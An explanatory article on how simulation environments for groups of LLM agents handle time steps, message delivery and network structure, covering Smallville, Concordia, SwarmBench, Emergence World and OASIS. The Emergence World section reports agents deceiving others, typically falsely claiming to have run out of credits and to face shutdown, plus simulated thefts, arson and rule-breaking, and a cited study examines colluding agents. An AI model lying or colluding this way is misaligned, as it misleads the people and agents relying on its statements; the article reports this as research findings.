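# Simulation environments for groups of LLM agents: time steps, message broadcast and social-network structure

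## What a simulation environment decides for its agents

A multi-agent simulation environment is a program that runs a shared world for a group of agents. Researchers have built many that use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to study how news, opinions and habits spread through a group. The number of agents varies widely. *Synergistic Simulations* (Sprigler, Drobek and colleagues, 2024) puts two roommates in a simulated flat. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) simulates opinion changes across a network of a billion agents, using a small model that imitates the LLM for most of the decisions.

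An LLM only maps text to text. Between calls it has no clock, no location and no way to receive messages. If the model playing an agent called Ada writes "I tell Ben that the bridge is closed," Ben learns this only if a program copies the news into the text that his model reads next. The program could also delay the news for an hour, show it to the whole town, or drop it because Ben is out of earshot. The program also keeps the agents separate by storing a message history for each. Sprigler and colleagues ran all their agents on a single LLM, and only the message histories differed from one agent to the next.

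The environment also applies the rules. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to find the killers hidden among them. The environment switches between day and night, opens the discussion periods, handles the voting, and then sends each agent an update on the state of the game.

### One time step, in order

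A time step, or round, is one tick of the simulation clock. In a typical environment it runs like this:

1. The program selects the agents that will act. It may take all of them, go down a list, or draw at random using an activation probability, which is the chance that a given agent gets to act in a given step.
2. For each selected agent it builds an observation: the part of the world's state that this agent may see, written out as text.
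3. It joins the observation to the agent's persona (the text that tells the agent who it is supposed to be), its stored memories and some instructions, and calls the model with the result.
4. It parses the reply, which means searching the returned text for an action it can recognise.
5. It applies the action to the shared state. Ben moves to the café, or a post gains a like.
6. It delivers messages, so that they turn up in other agents' later observations.
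7. It advances the clock.

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, express the same loop mathematically. At time *t* the world consists of an environment state *e*, a network *g* and outside conditions *c*, such as a policy or a news event. A visibility mechanism uses these three to produce an observation *o* for each agent, and then a scheduler uses the same three to select the agents that may act. Each active agent draws an action *a* from a probability distribution P(*a* | *o*, *m*; *ℓ*), where *m* is its mental state (memory, beliefs, preferences) and *ℓ* is the model with its prompt template and tools. After the agents have updated their mental states, a transition function uses the old state and all the actions to produce the next environment and network. In this formula the scheduler does not depend on the observations, so a program can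 run it first and write observations only for the agents that will act.

Only one of these functions uses the LLM. The rest is ordinary code written by a researcher, which *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) divides into the environment proper and the simulation engine. The environment forms observations and resolves actions. The engine determines which agents are active, whether they act at once or in turn, and how much each may do per turn. Most existing simulators combine the two in a single program, so the word "environment" can cover both.

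Small choices in this code can change the results substantially. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) cites an experiment by Ye and colleagues that changed the layout of the agents' personas from prose to a bullet list to a table without changing their content. The rate of cooperation moved by as much as 76 percentage points on one model but by about one point on another, so this sensitivity can't be assumed in advance.

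### Three ways to run the clock

Under synchronous updating, all agents decide from the same earlier state and their actions take effect together, so no agent can react to anything said in the current step. *SimWorld* (2025), a simulated city, has a synchronous mode that moves to the next step only after every agent has submitted an action. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) model information the same way, with what an agent receives at step *t* + 1 being a function of the internal states of all agents at step *t*. The designer chooses the length of a step. In *GenWorld* (2026), another city simulation, it is typically 15 simulated minutes.

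Under asynchronous updating, agents act at different moments, and later ones see what earlier ones did. The simplest version is sequential. Sprigler and colleagues describe the environment to one agent, let it choose an action, and apply that action before moving to the next agent. A looser version lets each agent run at its own speed. In the asynchronous mode of *SimWorld*, agents submit actions whenever they are ready, and every 0.1 seconds the environment processes those that have arrived. In *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark built on multiplayer shooting games, the game advances at fixed intervals regardless, and an agent with no valid action ready gets a preset default. A model's speed therefore affects its behaviour, since a slow model spends much of the game taking the default action.

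An event queue replaces the regular round of turns. The program keeps a list of future events sorted by time, carries out the earliest, and adds any new events it causes. *Gaia2* (2026), a test environment for LLM agents, gives the example of a friend's message that arrives one minute after the start. In *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), an event carries its originator, intended recipients and content, so a message is one kind of event. The billion-agent system of Guan and colleagues also uses a queue, and an agent's action can add events to it. Agents can schedule their own activity too. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), each agent reports when it next intends to log in, and the program shifts that time by a random amount and wakes the agent then.

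It would be easy to file all this under engineering. Li and Tao call scheduling "part of the model" instead, because a different schedule changes what each agent has seen by the time it decides. Timing has effects of its own as well. According to *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026), clocks that give everyone regular turns tend to spread each agent's activity evenly at random over time, unless the designer adds a mechanism by which one action makes another more likely. Human activity online usually comes in bursts. A simulation that lacks them may have a fault in its clock and none in its agents. (Whether agents speak all at once or one at a time can also change where their opinions end up, which is a matter for the experiments on opinion exchange.)

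### Four media

The interaction medium is the channel through which agents perceive one another. In a broadcast, one message goes to every agent. Sprigler and colleagues had agents discuss a programming problem in a broadcast chatroom, which is a list of text strings that the program relays to all the other agents. A local broadcast reaches every agent within some range, like speech in a room. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) uses a local broadcast for simulated social events, where an agent observes only what happens within its perceptual range and stores it as a memory. When agents meet in simulated places, as in Smallville, moving around town therefore changes what an agent can know.

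Other environments deliver messages only to the sender's neighbours, meaning the agents with a direct link to the sender. *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation* (2026) describes a cycle of gather, update and scatter, in which an agent collects text from its neighbours, the model revises the agent's state, and the result goes back out along the same links. The remaining common medium is the ranked feed of social media platforms, which OASIS simulates at scale. A scoring rule picks a few items from all posts for each agent to see, so Ben sees Ada's post about the bridge only if the rule selects it for him.

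### From reply to action

The action handler is the part of the environment that turns an agent's output into a valid change of state or rejects it. Designers can give it a fixed menu of actions. *A Survey on LLM-based Multi-Agent System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists "like", "comment" and "follow" as typical entries in social media simulations. A fixed menu makes it easy to match replies to actions and count the results, but agents cannot do anything the designer did not foresee.

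The alternative is free text, which needs an interpreter. An agent in *SimWorld* may write "sit on the nearest chair", and a planning module breaks that down into movements the city can execute. In Concordia, a software library for such simulations, agents describe their intentions in ordinary language and a "Game Master" translates them into effects, as *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Free text can be ambiguous, though. Li and Tao point out that one utterance can mix narration, intention and action. "I decide to warn Ben and hurry to the bridge" could be a plan, a message, a move, or a bit of each. They also warn that if the rules determine nearly everything, the LLM merely supplies a story around an outcome that the designer has already fixed. Many systems combine the two approaches by allowing free wording inside a structured format such as JSON, a standard way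 of labelling data. Mou, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual to Society*, note that such structure may reduce the ambiguity and redundancy of natural language.

Agents also produce output that the program can't interpret. In Sprigler and colleagues' simulation, one agent ignored the flat it was supposed to live in and invented another world. Two agents that had to bake a cake together had trouble choosing functions that existed and filling in the right arguments. To stop agents inventing worlds, Sprigler and colleagues used a stricter moderator (another LLM that checked whether actions were feasible) and an explicit list of permitted actions. These agents ran on a small model from 2023. Current models make such errors far less often. In the simple two-choice game that Downes and colleagues ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the parser failed on under 1% of replies. Having more actions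 to choose from leaves more room for error, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists overly large action spaces among the usual causes of invalid behaviour.

When an agent's reply is invalid, the handler can do nothing, call the model again with the same or an amended prompt, or substitute a default or random action. The choice changes the simulation, because doing nothing makes the agent look silent to the others, while a random action adds noise that they will read as a real choice. Yet designers rarely report which option they chose. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 LLM simulations and could not determine the retry policy in 85% of them. They found no report of how often parsing failed in 93%. Only one person coded the simulations, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gaps are large enough that they would remain even if another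 coder disagreed with many of the judgments. How much the missing information matters depends on how often replies fail. When Downes and colleagues replaced one fallback rule with another in their own game, the result stayed the same because the program almost never needed the fallback.

### Who can reach whom

A network is a set of agents and the links between them. An agent's degree is its number of neighbours. A hub is an agent with many more links than most. The diameter of a network is the number of links on the shortest path between its two most distant agents.

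In a fully connected network, also called a well-mixed population, every agent is linked to every other. In a regular network, all agents have the same number of links, or degree; the simplest sparse example is a ring, where each agent has two neighbours. Heterogeneous networks have unequal degrees and often a few large hubs. Guan and colleagues generate these with the well-known Barabási–Albert model, in which new agents are more likely to link to agents that already have many links. They treat the top 20% of agents by degree as influencers and everyone else as their audience.

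An example with eight agents shows how the network affects the spread of news. One agent starts with the news that the bridge is closed. The clock is synchronous, and in every round each agent sends one message to all its neighbours, including the news if it has it. In a fully connected group, which amounts to a broadcast, all eight agents have the news after one round, which takes 8 × 7 = 56 message readings. In a ring, the news moves one link in each direction per round, so the number of agents who have it goes from one to three, five, seven and finally eight. This takes four rounds, with 8 × 2 = 16 readings in each. In a star, the extreme case of a heterogeneous network, one hub links to seven agents who have no other links. The table assumes that the news starts with one of these seven.

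| Eight agents | Degree | Diameter | Readings per round | Rounds needed | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7 | 1 | 56 | 1 | 56 |
| Ring | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| Star | 7 for the hub, 1 for the others | 2 | 14 | 2 | 28 |

The ring requires fewer readings per round than full broadcast but slightly more overall. Its main advantage is that no agent has to read more than two messages at a time, and this advantage grows with the group. With 1,000 agents, full broadcast requires 999,000 readings per round, because each agent must read 999 messages before it answers. Chen and colleagues name this combinatorial explosion as a main drawback of fully connected communication. The ring requires only 2,000 readings per round but takes 500 rounds, for a total of 1,000,000.

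How the environment schedules turns also affects how fast news spreads. If the eight agents in the ring act one after another in ring order, starting with the one who has the news, the news reaches all of them in one round, because each agent reads what the previous one has just written.

All these figures measure only delivery. An agent may ignore the message, misread it, or choose to mention something else. Li and Tao complain that simulations often treat agents as aware of information simply because it exists. The effect of an agent failing to pass on news also depends on the network. Under full broadcast, no agent needs to relay it. In the ring, if one neighbour doesn't relay the news, it has to go the long way round, which takes six rounds instead of four. In the star, the news stops spreading if the hub fails to relay it.

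### AI agents, or people?

According to Sarangi and colleagues, researchers run these simulations to model human societies and to model systems of interacting AI agents.

When researchers study AI agents for their own sake, the agents' behavior is itself the phenomenon of interest. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that groups of AI agents deserve such study because agents that buy, sell and negotiate for their users might herd, collude or pass on false information, whether or not people would do the same. Ferrarotti and colleagues call for a "sociology of machines" for similar reasons. The hard question for this research is whether the testbed resembles the systems people deploy. Lee and colleagues think that no existing system is a full society of agents, which by their criteria needs individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large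 population with lasting interactions. They find that simulations so far have only some of these.

Researchers who use a simulation to study people have to show that its agents behave enough like them. Wu and colleagues warn that patterns in a simulation may reflect quirks of the LLM instead of social dynamics. Their main worry is that the models behave like an "average persona". In a number-choosing game, GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as human players (33, 50 and 66) but picked the less popular ones far less often. This could matter a lot when the outcome depends on a few unusual people, such as those who start a trend. Of the 21 simulation studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, fewer than half explicitly checked whether their agents varied as people do, and most of those that checked found less variety.

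The same result can therefore be a finding about AI agents and a defect in a model of people, as when posts travel less far among agents than among people. The Trust Game that Guan and colleagues ran is harder to judge. One agent receives $10 and sends any part of it to a stranger, the program triples the amount, and the stranger decides how much to return. The agents' personas came from real answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. With both of the LLMs tested, agents with more education sent more money, though the average amount differed between the models. This is solid evidence of how these two models play educated characters. Guan and colleagues also read the agreement between the models as a sign of a robust social pattern. They may be right, but two models that learned from similar text could also share a stereotype about educated people. Only a comparison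 with human players of the same game would show whether the pattern holds for people.

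## Smallville and Concordia: agents that meet in simulated places

Research on simulated towns of LLM agents largely starts with Smallville, a village of 25 characters that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) describe in *Generative Agents*. The village resembles the game The Sims and has houses, a café, a bar, shops and a college. Each character starts with a one-paragraph description of its job, family and acquaintances. The program splits this description into phrases and stores them as the character's first memories. All 25 characters ran on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT.

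### How a step works in Smallville

The program runs the agents one after another, and its clock nominally advances one game minute per real second, so two game days would take 48 minutes. The two-day run that Park and colleagues report cost thousands of dollars and took several real days, so the clock evidently ran far slower than that, probably because the program had to wait for the model.

Even when agents are called in turn, later ones may not see what earlier ones have just done. At each time step, a server reads the agents' changes from a shared data file, moves the characters, and updates the objects they are using. It then sends each agent a description of every character and object within a preset visual range. If the server works strictly in this order, movements take effect together the next time it reads the file. Conversations, however, run in sequence, because the program writes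 each line in reply to the one before until one of the two speakers decides to stop.

An agent knows only the parts of the village it has seen. It starts with a map of its home, workplace and usual shops, and adds other places as it visits them. The map can go out of date. For example, if Ben empties the café's refrigerator after Ada leaves, her map still shows it as full until she comes back.

Everything an agent perceives goes into its memory stream, which soon grows too long for a prompt. To choose what the model should read, the program gives each memory a score:

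score = recency + importance + relevance

The recency score shrinks by 0.5% for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is the model's rating of the memory from 1 to 10 (2 for tidying a room, 8 for asking someone out on a date). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them up, and puts the highest-scoring memories in the prompt. This affects how news spreads, since an agent who has heard about a party is unlikely to mention it to a friend unless that memory is in the prompt.

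Agents plan each day in five to eight blocks, which the model later breaks down into activities of 5 to 15 minutes. At every step, an agent can stick to its plan or react to something it has noticed. When an agent called Eddy decides to take a short walk, the program prompts the model to choose a suitable area from those he knows, then a part of that area, and so on down to his family's garden. Ordinary path-finding code then moves him there. If an action involves an object, the program also prompts the model for the object's new state. Making an espresso, for example, changes the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee".

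The program did not enforce the village's customs. Shops closed at around 5 pm, but a few agents walked in later. Others entered a one-person dormitory bathroom while someone was inside, because they assumed that dormitory bathrooms fit several people. Park and colleagues suggest changing the room's description to "one-person bathroom", though a lock in the code would be more reliable.

### Who heard about the party

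At the start of the diffusion test, only Sam knew he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew she was planning a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe. Park and colleagues let the village run for two game days without intervening and then interviewed all 25 agents.

| | Start | After two game days |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who knew of Sam's candidacy | 1 (4%) | 8 (32%) |
| Agents who knew of the party | 1 (4%) | 13 (52%) |
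| Density of the acquaintance network | 0.167 | 0.74 |

Two agents count as acquainted if each reports knowing of the other, and density is the share of all possible pairs that are acquainted. With 25 agents there are 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs, so the number of acquainted pairs rose from about 50 to about 222.

An LLM can easily claim to have heard news that it hasn't. The researchers therefore searched the memory stream of every agent that said it knew about the party or the election, and in each case they found the conversation in which the agent had learned the news. They also checked the agents' answers about whom they knew and found that 6 of 453 (1.3%) were invented.

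This procedure detects false claims of knowledge but not false denials, which Smallville's agents also made. In a separate set of interviews, an agent called Rajiv, who had heard that Sam was running, said he hadn't been following the election closely. Tom wasn't sure there was a party, yet he remembered planning to discuss the election with Isabella there. The table therefore counts agents who could recall the news when asked, and more may have heard it. A yes-or-no question also misses distortion. Isabella knew about Sam's candidacy but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed.

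Twelve agents besides Isabella heard about the party, and five of them came. Three of the other seven said conflicting commitments kept them away. When asked, the remaining four expressed interest, but they had not put the party in their plans for the day.

The test shows that news can travel through a group of LLM agents by conversation alone, without anyone scripting who tells whom, which was a useful result in 2023. But it was one run with one model and one map, so the percentages are little evidence of how fast news usually spreads, even in Smallville. The run also doesn't show why the party became better known than the election. The reason may be that Isabella met customers all day at the café where she worked, that someone planning a party has an obvious reason to tell people, or just chance. Several runs in which Isabella stood for mayor and Sam gave the party would help to separate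 these explanations.

Park and colleagues also observed that Smallville's agents were too polite and cooperative, and attributed this to the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Isabella rarely said no when other agents proposed turning her party into a Shakespeare reading or a networking event. Such agents may also be more willing than real villagers to stop, chat and pass on information. The paper's more controlled experiment doesn't settle this, because it tested agents one at a time. In that experiment, 100 people ranked interview answers by believability. They preferred the full system's answers to those from versions without some or all of its memory, and to those that crowdworkers had written in character.

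### Concordia and its game master

In Smallville, only the model's common sense kept agents out of a closed shop. In Concordia, which comes from Google DeepMind, the game master decides whether an attempt succeeds. The name comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where one player describes the world and rules on what the others try to do in it. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced the library in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. One action goes through these stages:

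1. The agent stores its latest observations, which are sentences in English. It may receive several before it acts, or none.
2. Its components each write a short text about one aspect of its situation, such as its plans or its finances. A component can call the model or run ordinary code. One for hunger, for instance, could count the calories the agent has eaten.
3. The model reads these texts and states what the agent attempts, such as "Alex makes breakfast".
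4. The game master compares the attempt with its own record of the world and writes an event statement, which defines what actually happened.
5. It updates the grounded variables. These are quantities that the experimenter wants to track exactly, such as money or votes.
6. It decides who noticed the event and sends each of them an observation. The others receive nothing.

The fourth stage draws an event *e* from a probability distribution, written *e* ~ P(· | *z*, *a*), where *z* is the text that describes the state of the world and *a* is the attempt. The same attempt in the same situation may therefore succeed in one run and fail in another. The language model only chose the agents' actions in the loop that Li and Tao describe, but in Concordia it can also determine what those actions change and who sees the result.

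The game master also runs the clock. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas et al., 2025) describes three engines, one for each main type of clock: synchronous (which the paper calls simultaneous), sequential and asynchronous. The simultaneous engine suits a market in which traders submit their orders at the same moment, because if they went in turn, the last trader could respond to everyone else's orders. The game master has to resolve any conflicts that simultaneous actions produce, such as two agents buying the same bicycle. The sequential engine suits turn-based situations such as conversation, where the order of speakers is either fixed in advance or chosen by the game master along the way. The asynchronous engine suits social media, where people post whenever they like. An agent takes at most one action per step, but a step can stand for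 any length of time.

### One payment under two kinds of rules

Suppose Ada has $10 and writes: "I pay Ben $15 for his bicycle and ride to the bridge."

Under hard-coded rules, the program finds a payment of $15 in this sentence, compares it with Ada's balance, and rejects it. Ben keeps his bicycle, Ada keeps her money, and the ride never happens. The outcome is the same every time. But Ada can't offer $10 now and $5 next week unless a designer has written a rule for credit.

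A game master that is purely a language model could handle credit without any preparation. It might write that Ben accepts the $10 and a promise. That outcome is sensible, but the game master has made Ben's decision for him, and in another run it might have him refuse. It might also overlook Ada's balance, in which case the simulation gains $5 that no agent had and every later price is slightly wrong.

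Concordia can combine the two approaches, with code holding the balances and blocking the payment while the model turns the failure into an event that the characters can respond to. For example, Ada counts her money and finds that she is $5 short, and Ben decides for himself how to respond on his next turn. Vezhnevets and colleagues use money as an example of a grounded variable for this reason. The 2025 version of the library lets designers set how closely the game master must follow fixed rules.

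The mixture mostly keeps the simulation consistent, at least for quantities that somebody thought to track. Bias is harder to deal with. Anyone who reads the code can find a fixed rule that is unfair or unrealistic, but a game master's habits aren't written down anywhere. If it granted credit more often to characters with university degrees, those characters would end up with more bicycles, and a researcher could mistake this for an effect of how the agents treat one another. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that language models probably represent stereotypes of human groups, and that agents will share the biases of the culture that produced their model. Their warning is about agents, but a game master built on the same kind of model is open to the same problem. If one model plays both parts, the bias may also be harder to notice, because the agents will tend to accept the game master's rulings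 as normal.

Researchers can test for this by resubmitting the same attempts with the characters' backgrounds swapped, or by changing only the game master's model. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend varying wording and details that shouldn't matter, to check that they don't. They add that such tests can't replace a comparison with what real people do.

A study of how news spreads needs particular care at the sixth stage, because the more often the game master lets bystanders overhear, the faster news will spread. Setting in code the distance at which agents can overhear avoids this dependence on the game master.

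### Speech with a fixed range

*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes SwarmBench, a set of coordination tasks on a grid where distance determines which agents receive a message. Each agent sees the 5 × 5 cells around it. In every round it chooses an action and may add a short message, which the program broadcasts to nearby agents without the sender's name. They read it in the next round. An agent that reads two warnings may therefore be unable to tell whether they came from two neighbours or from one that repeated itself.

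Ruan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict each agent's next action from what it saw and the messages it read. In several tasks, scrambling the messages made the predictions worse than scrambling the view did, which suggests that agents paid attention to what they were told. Yet the group's success was only weakly related to the content of the messages, and strongly related to the agents' physical movements. The agents may have followed poor advice. Messages may also predict actions partly because neighbours are in similar situations. For example, two agents chasing the same prey will write about it and also move towards it. Comparing runs with and without messages would be a more direct test. The models date from early 2025, so their low scores on many of the tasks are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

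Widening the agents' view from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 cells generally improved results, but widening it to 7 × 7 brought little more and slightly hurt performance in a task where agents push a heavy obstacle together. Ruan and colleagues suspect that the longer description made it harder for the model to pick out what mattered. By default, the agents remembered only their last five observations, and some forgot where their nest was after a while away from it.

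*Minimal Local Simulation Foundations for LLM- and VLM-Driven Agents* (Hyodo, 2026) presents SD-AgentFoundry-2D, a small teaching simulator that delivers messages sooner. At each step the program finds which agents are close enough to talk, asks each of them for a message, delivers all the messages, asks each agent for an action, and only then moves the agents. Agents inside a café or library can talk only to others in the same place.

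The difference from SwarmBench matters in an emergency. Suppose Ada sees a fire and Ben, standing nearby, is about to walk towards it. In SwarmBench, Ben moves before he reads her warning, whereas in SD-AgentFoundry-2D he reads it first and can turn around. But the warning spreads through a crowd no faster, because in both systems Ben has already written his message for the current time step when he reads Ada's, and can pass the news on only in the next step.

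Fires in SD-AgentFoundry-2D have a perception radius. Agents inside it receive the fire's intensity and their distance from it, while agents outside can learn about it only from messages. The simulator is well suited to testing how information spreads, because the program can determine exactly which agents could have perceived the fire. If an agent that has never been within range mentions the fire, it either heard about it or made it up, and one can tell which from the message log. Hyodo hasn't run such a test. The paper reports one example with 20 agents and two fires, in which ten agents were within range of at least one fire after seven steps. It presents the example as a demonstration of the software, not as evidence about how agents behave. The example can't be repeated exactly, because the configuration offers no way to fix the random starting positions and personas.

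### A town that keeps running

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026), from the company Emergence AI, describes a town designed to run continuously for as long as researchers want. Its clock and weather follow New York City's, and its agents can read real news. The researchers ran five versions for 15 days each, with ten agents per version. They call these days both "real-time" and "simulated", which makes sense if one simulated day lasts one real day. The agents' energy drains constantly, and they die if it reaches zero.

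Agents can act only by calling one of more than 120 tools. Many tools work only in certain places, and the program enforces this whatever the agent writes. For example, an agent can speak or whisper directly to another only if both are in the same location. But location limits the spread of news much less than in Smallville, because one tool broadcasts to everyone, another sends messages that the recipient can read later, and the town has a billboard, blogs and a daily newspaper written by a separate LLM. Each agent's prompt also lists where all the others are.

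The five versions had the same rules and roles but different models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived and committed no crimes. With Gemini 3 Flash, all ten also survived, but thefts, arson and assaults mounted throughout. With Grok 4.1 Fast, all the agents died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents also died out, without ever voting in the town hall. In a town that mixed the four models, three agents survived.

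Akkil and colleagues repeated each version several times and report that the general outcome was consistent, whereas Smallville was run only once. Their detailed figures, however, come from one run per version. A fifteen-day run gives researchers more to observe than a two-day run, but it is still a single run, because the later days depend on the earlier ones.

Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in an all-Grok town and in 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. They may be right, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles, and the all-Grok town collapsed so quickly that its rate covers only a brief crisis. The prompt was also inconsistent about violence, listing punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence and then adding that physical violence was criminal.

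The researchers also looked for lies, and they had more evidence to check statements against than Smallville's interviewers did. They asked an LLM to flag deceptive statements and compared each one with the town's records. In the Claude town, which had no crimes, they confirmed 18 cases of fraud, typically an agent telling others that it had run out of credits and was about to shut down when its account showed otherwise. In the mixed town, the records confirmed only 12 of the 28 flagged statements. The false alarms included truthful reports of theft and arson.

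## OASIS: a simulated social media platform

On a social media platform, a ranking program chooses what each user sees, whereas in a simulated town an agent's position largely determines what it can hear. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulator that imitates either X (formerly Twitter) or Reddit and can hold up to a million agents. The open-source project CAMEL-AI maintains the software, and researchers still build on it. The original results are more dated than the design, because Yang and colleagues ran their agents mainly on Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model that current models far surpass. Their findings about how agents behave describe models of that generation.

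### Three minutes on the platform

OASIS keeps its shared state in a database, with tables for users, posts, comments, likes and follows, and a table that logs every action. Each time step represents three simulated minutes. According to CAMEL-AI's *How OASIS Works*, a step starts with the clock moving forward and the recommender picking new posts for the feeds. The active agents then read their feeds, the model generates each agent's response, and the server writes the results to the database.

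Suppose Ada posts that the bridge is closed. In the next step, the recommender may put her post on Ben's list. If Ben is active, he receives a random sample from that list, with each post's likes and comments. His model writes a short reason and then one or more actions in JSON, such as reposting Ada's news and following her. The server records both actions, and Ada's later posts can now reach Ben because he follows her.

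*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), which extends OASIS to study colluding agents, describes the agents as acting synchronously. This fits the feeds, since an agent can't see a post that appeared after the recommender ran. Like counts may be an exception. The agents' requests reach the server at different moments, so an agent whose request arrives late in a step may see likes from the same step.

Most agents sit out most steps. OASIS stores 24 activation probabilities for each agent, one per hour of the day. For agents modelled on real users, it calculates them like this:

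activation probability = the user's activity in that hour / the busiest user's activity in that hour

If Ada usually posts twice between 9 and 10 and the busiest user posts eight times, her probability of acting is 2/8 = 0.25. If the program applies this probability at each of the hour's 20 steps, Ada acts about five times in that hour and the busiest user acts 20 times. The formula keeps users in the same order of activity, but it can make everyone much more active than they really were.

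The full menu has 21 actions, including several that only affect what an agent sees, such as searching, muting someone or refreshing the feed. One option is to do nothing, with the explanation in the prompt that most of the time the agent doesn't feel like reposting or liking and just wants to look. Rewording that explanation may make chains of reposts longer or shorter, even if the network stays the same. The menu has since grown. The project page, CAMEL-AI's *OASIS*, advertises 23 actions, and the table in CAMEL-AI's *Actions* has 30, including group chats, reports of inappropriate posts, and interviews in which a researcher questions an agent during a run. Most experiments use far fewer actions.

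### Two ways to rank a feed

In the X version, an agent's feed mixes posts from accounts it follows with posts from strangers. The recommender sorts the posts from followed accounts by likes. It scores those from strangers as

score = R × F × S

where S is the similarity in meaning between the post and the agent's profile and recent posts. TwHIN-BERT, a language model trained on seven billion tweets, supplies the numbers for this comparison. R stands for recency and starts at 1 for a brand-new post. F depends on the author's followers and equals 1 for anyone with fewer than a thousand and 2 for an account with a million. A huge following therefore only doubles a post's score, while a post far from the agent's interests scores close to zero whoever wrote it.

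The Reddit version ignores interests and ranks posts in the same order for everyone, by a "hot score":

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀) / 45,000

Here u and d are the numbers of likes and dislikes, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed moment in December 2005. The sign is 1 if likes outnumber dislikes, −1 if dislikes outnumber likes, and 0 if they are equal.

For two posts with positive net votes, a tenfold lead in net votes adds 1 to the score's logarithmic term, and posting 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later adds 1 to its time term. A post with 100 net likes therefore ties with one that has 10 and is 12.5 hours newer. Early votes count most, because going from 1 net like to 10 raises the score as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

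The formula behaves quite differently when a post's likes and dislikes are nearly equal. For a post written in 2024, the time term is about 13,000, so the post scores about 13,000 with one net like, 0 with equal likes and dislikes, and about −13,000 with one net dislike. A single dislike can therefore put a new post below any post with a positive balance, no matter how old.

The Reddit version uses a different clock, which can multiply real time by a constant to give posts within one step different ages. The constant defaults to 60 in CAMEL-AI's *Platform*. In one Reddit experiment, a step took about 20 seconds to compute with 100 agents and 15 minutes with 10,000. At the default speed, a step would last 20 simulated minutes in the small run and 15 simulated hours in the large one, which is long enough for a new post to outrank one with ten times its votes. Yang and colleagues may have used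 another constant, but with any fixed constant, posts age more per step when the step takes longer to compute.

Feed size is another setting to watch. By default, the current software shows three posts from followed accounts and one recommended post per refresh. Such choices are one reason why *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for these audits.

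### 198 real cascades

A cascade is a chain of sharing in which people pass on a post because others did so before them. Yang and colleagues took 198 cascades, each involving 100 to 700 users, from two collections of Twitter data on rumours. They retrieved the users' profiles, follow links and earlier posts, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write fuller character descriptions. They released the original post among the agents, along with other posts from the hour before it, and ran the simulation for up to 50 steps, or 150 simulated minutes. Agents could like, repost, follow or do nothing.

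The researchers compared simulated and real curves for three measures of a cascade: scale, the number of users who have joined it; depth, the longest chain of reposts leading back to the original; and maximum breadth, the largest number of users at any one depth. For each curve, they calculated the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between the simulated and real values that gives extra weight to large misses, and divided it by the real final value. The result was around 30%. For a real cascade that ended with 200 users, the simulated scale would typically be off by about 60 users as the cascade spread.

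On average, the simulated cascades were about as large and as broad as the real ones, but too shallow. Yang and colleagues point out that errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The test was also easier than it looks, because they built the agents from the user IDs recorded in each cascade. The simulated population therefore consisted of people who had shared the post, and a simulated cascade could never grow larger than the real one. On the actual platform, many people scroll past a post, and a simulator meant to predict which posts spread widely has to model those people accurately too.

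Competing posts made the outcome less predictable. Yang and colleagues ran two of the simulations ten times each. All ten runs gave similar curves when there were no other posts, but only six did when 33 other posts were in circulation.

The OASIS paper attributes its shallow cascades to a simple recommender and thin user profiles, which capture celebrities better than the intermediaries who relay news from one circle to another. The feed may also shorten the chains directly, because an agent who reposts the original post is only one link from the source, even if a long chain of other users has already shared it. LLM agents can reproduce the depth of real cascades, however. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026), which simulates sharing to detect fake news early, did so with agents whose personas come from real users' comments.

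Yang and colleagues tested the importance of the platform's parts by removing or replacing them one at a time on 28 of the cascades. Without the recommender, most cascades ended early, typically after one popular account had reached its own followers. Some entertainment topics were an exception, because fans follow one another so densely that news can spread without recommendations. Replacing TwHIN-BERT with a small general-purpose model also made the results clearly worse, but ordinary BERT did about as well as TwHIN-BERT on the error measure.

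The OASIS paper also reports a test with every activation probability set to 1. The agents then acted far too often, and the simulation no longer matched the real cascades. This shows that the amount of activity matters, but it is weak evidence that the 24-hour pattern does, because a 150-minute run uses at most four of an agent's 24 hourly probabilities. A better test would set each agent's probability at every hour to that agent's own average, so that only the timing of activity changed.

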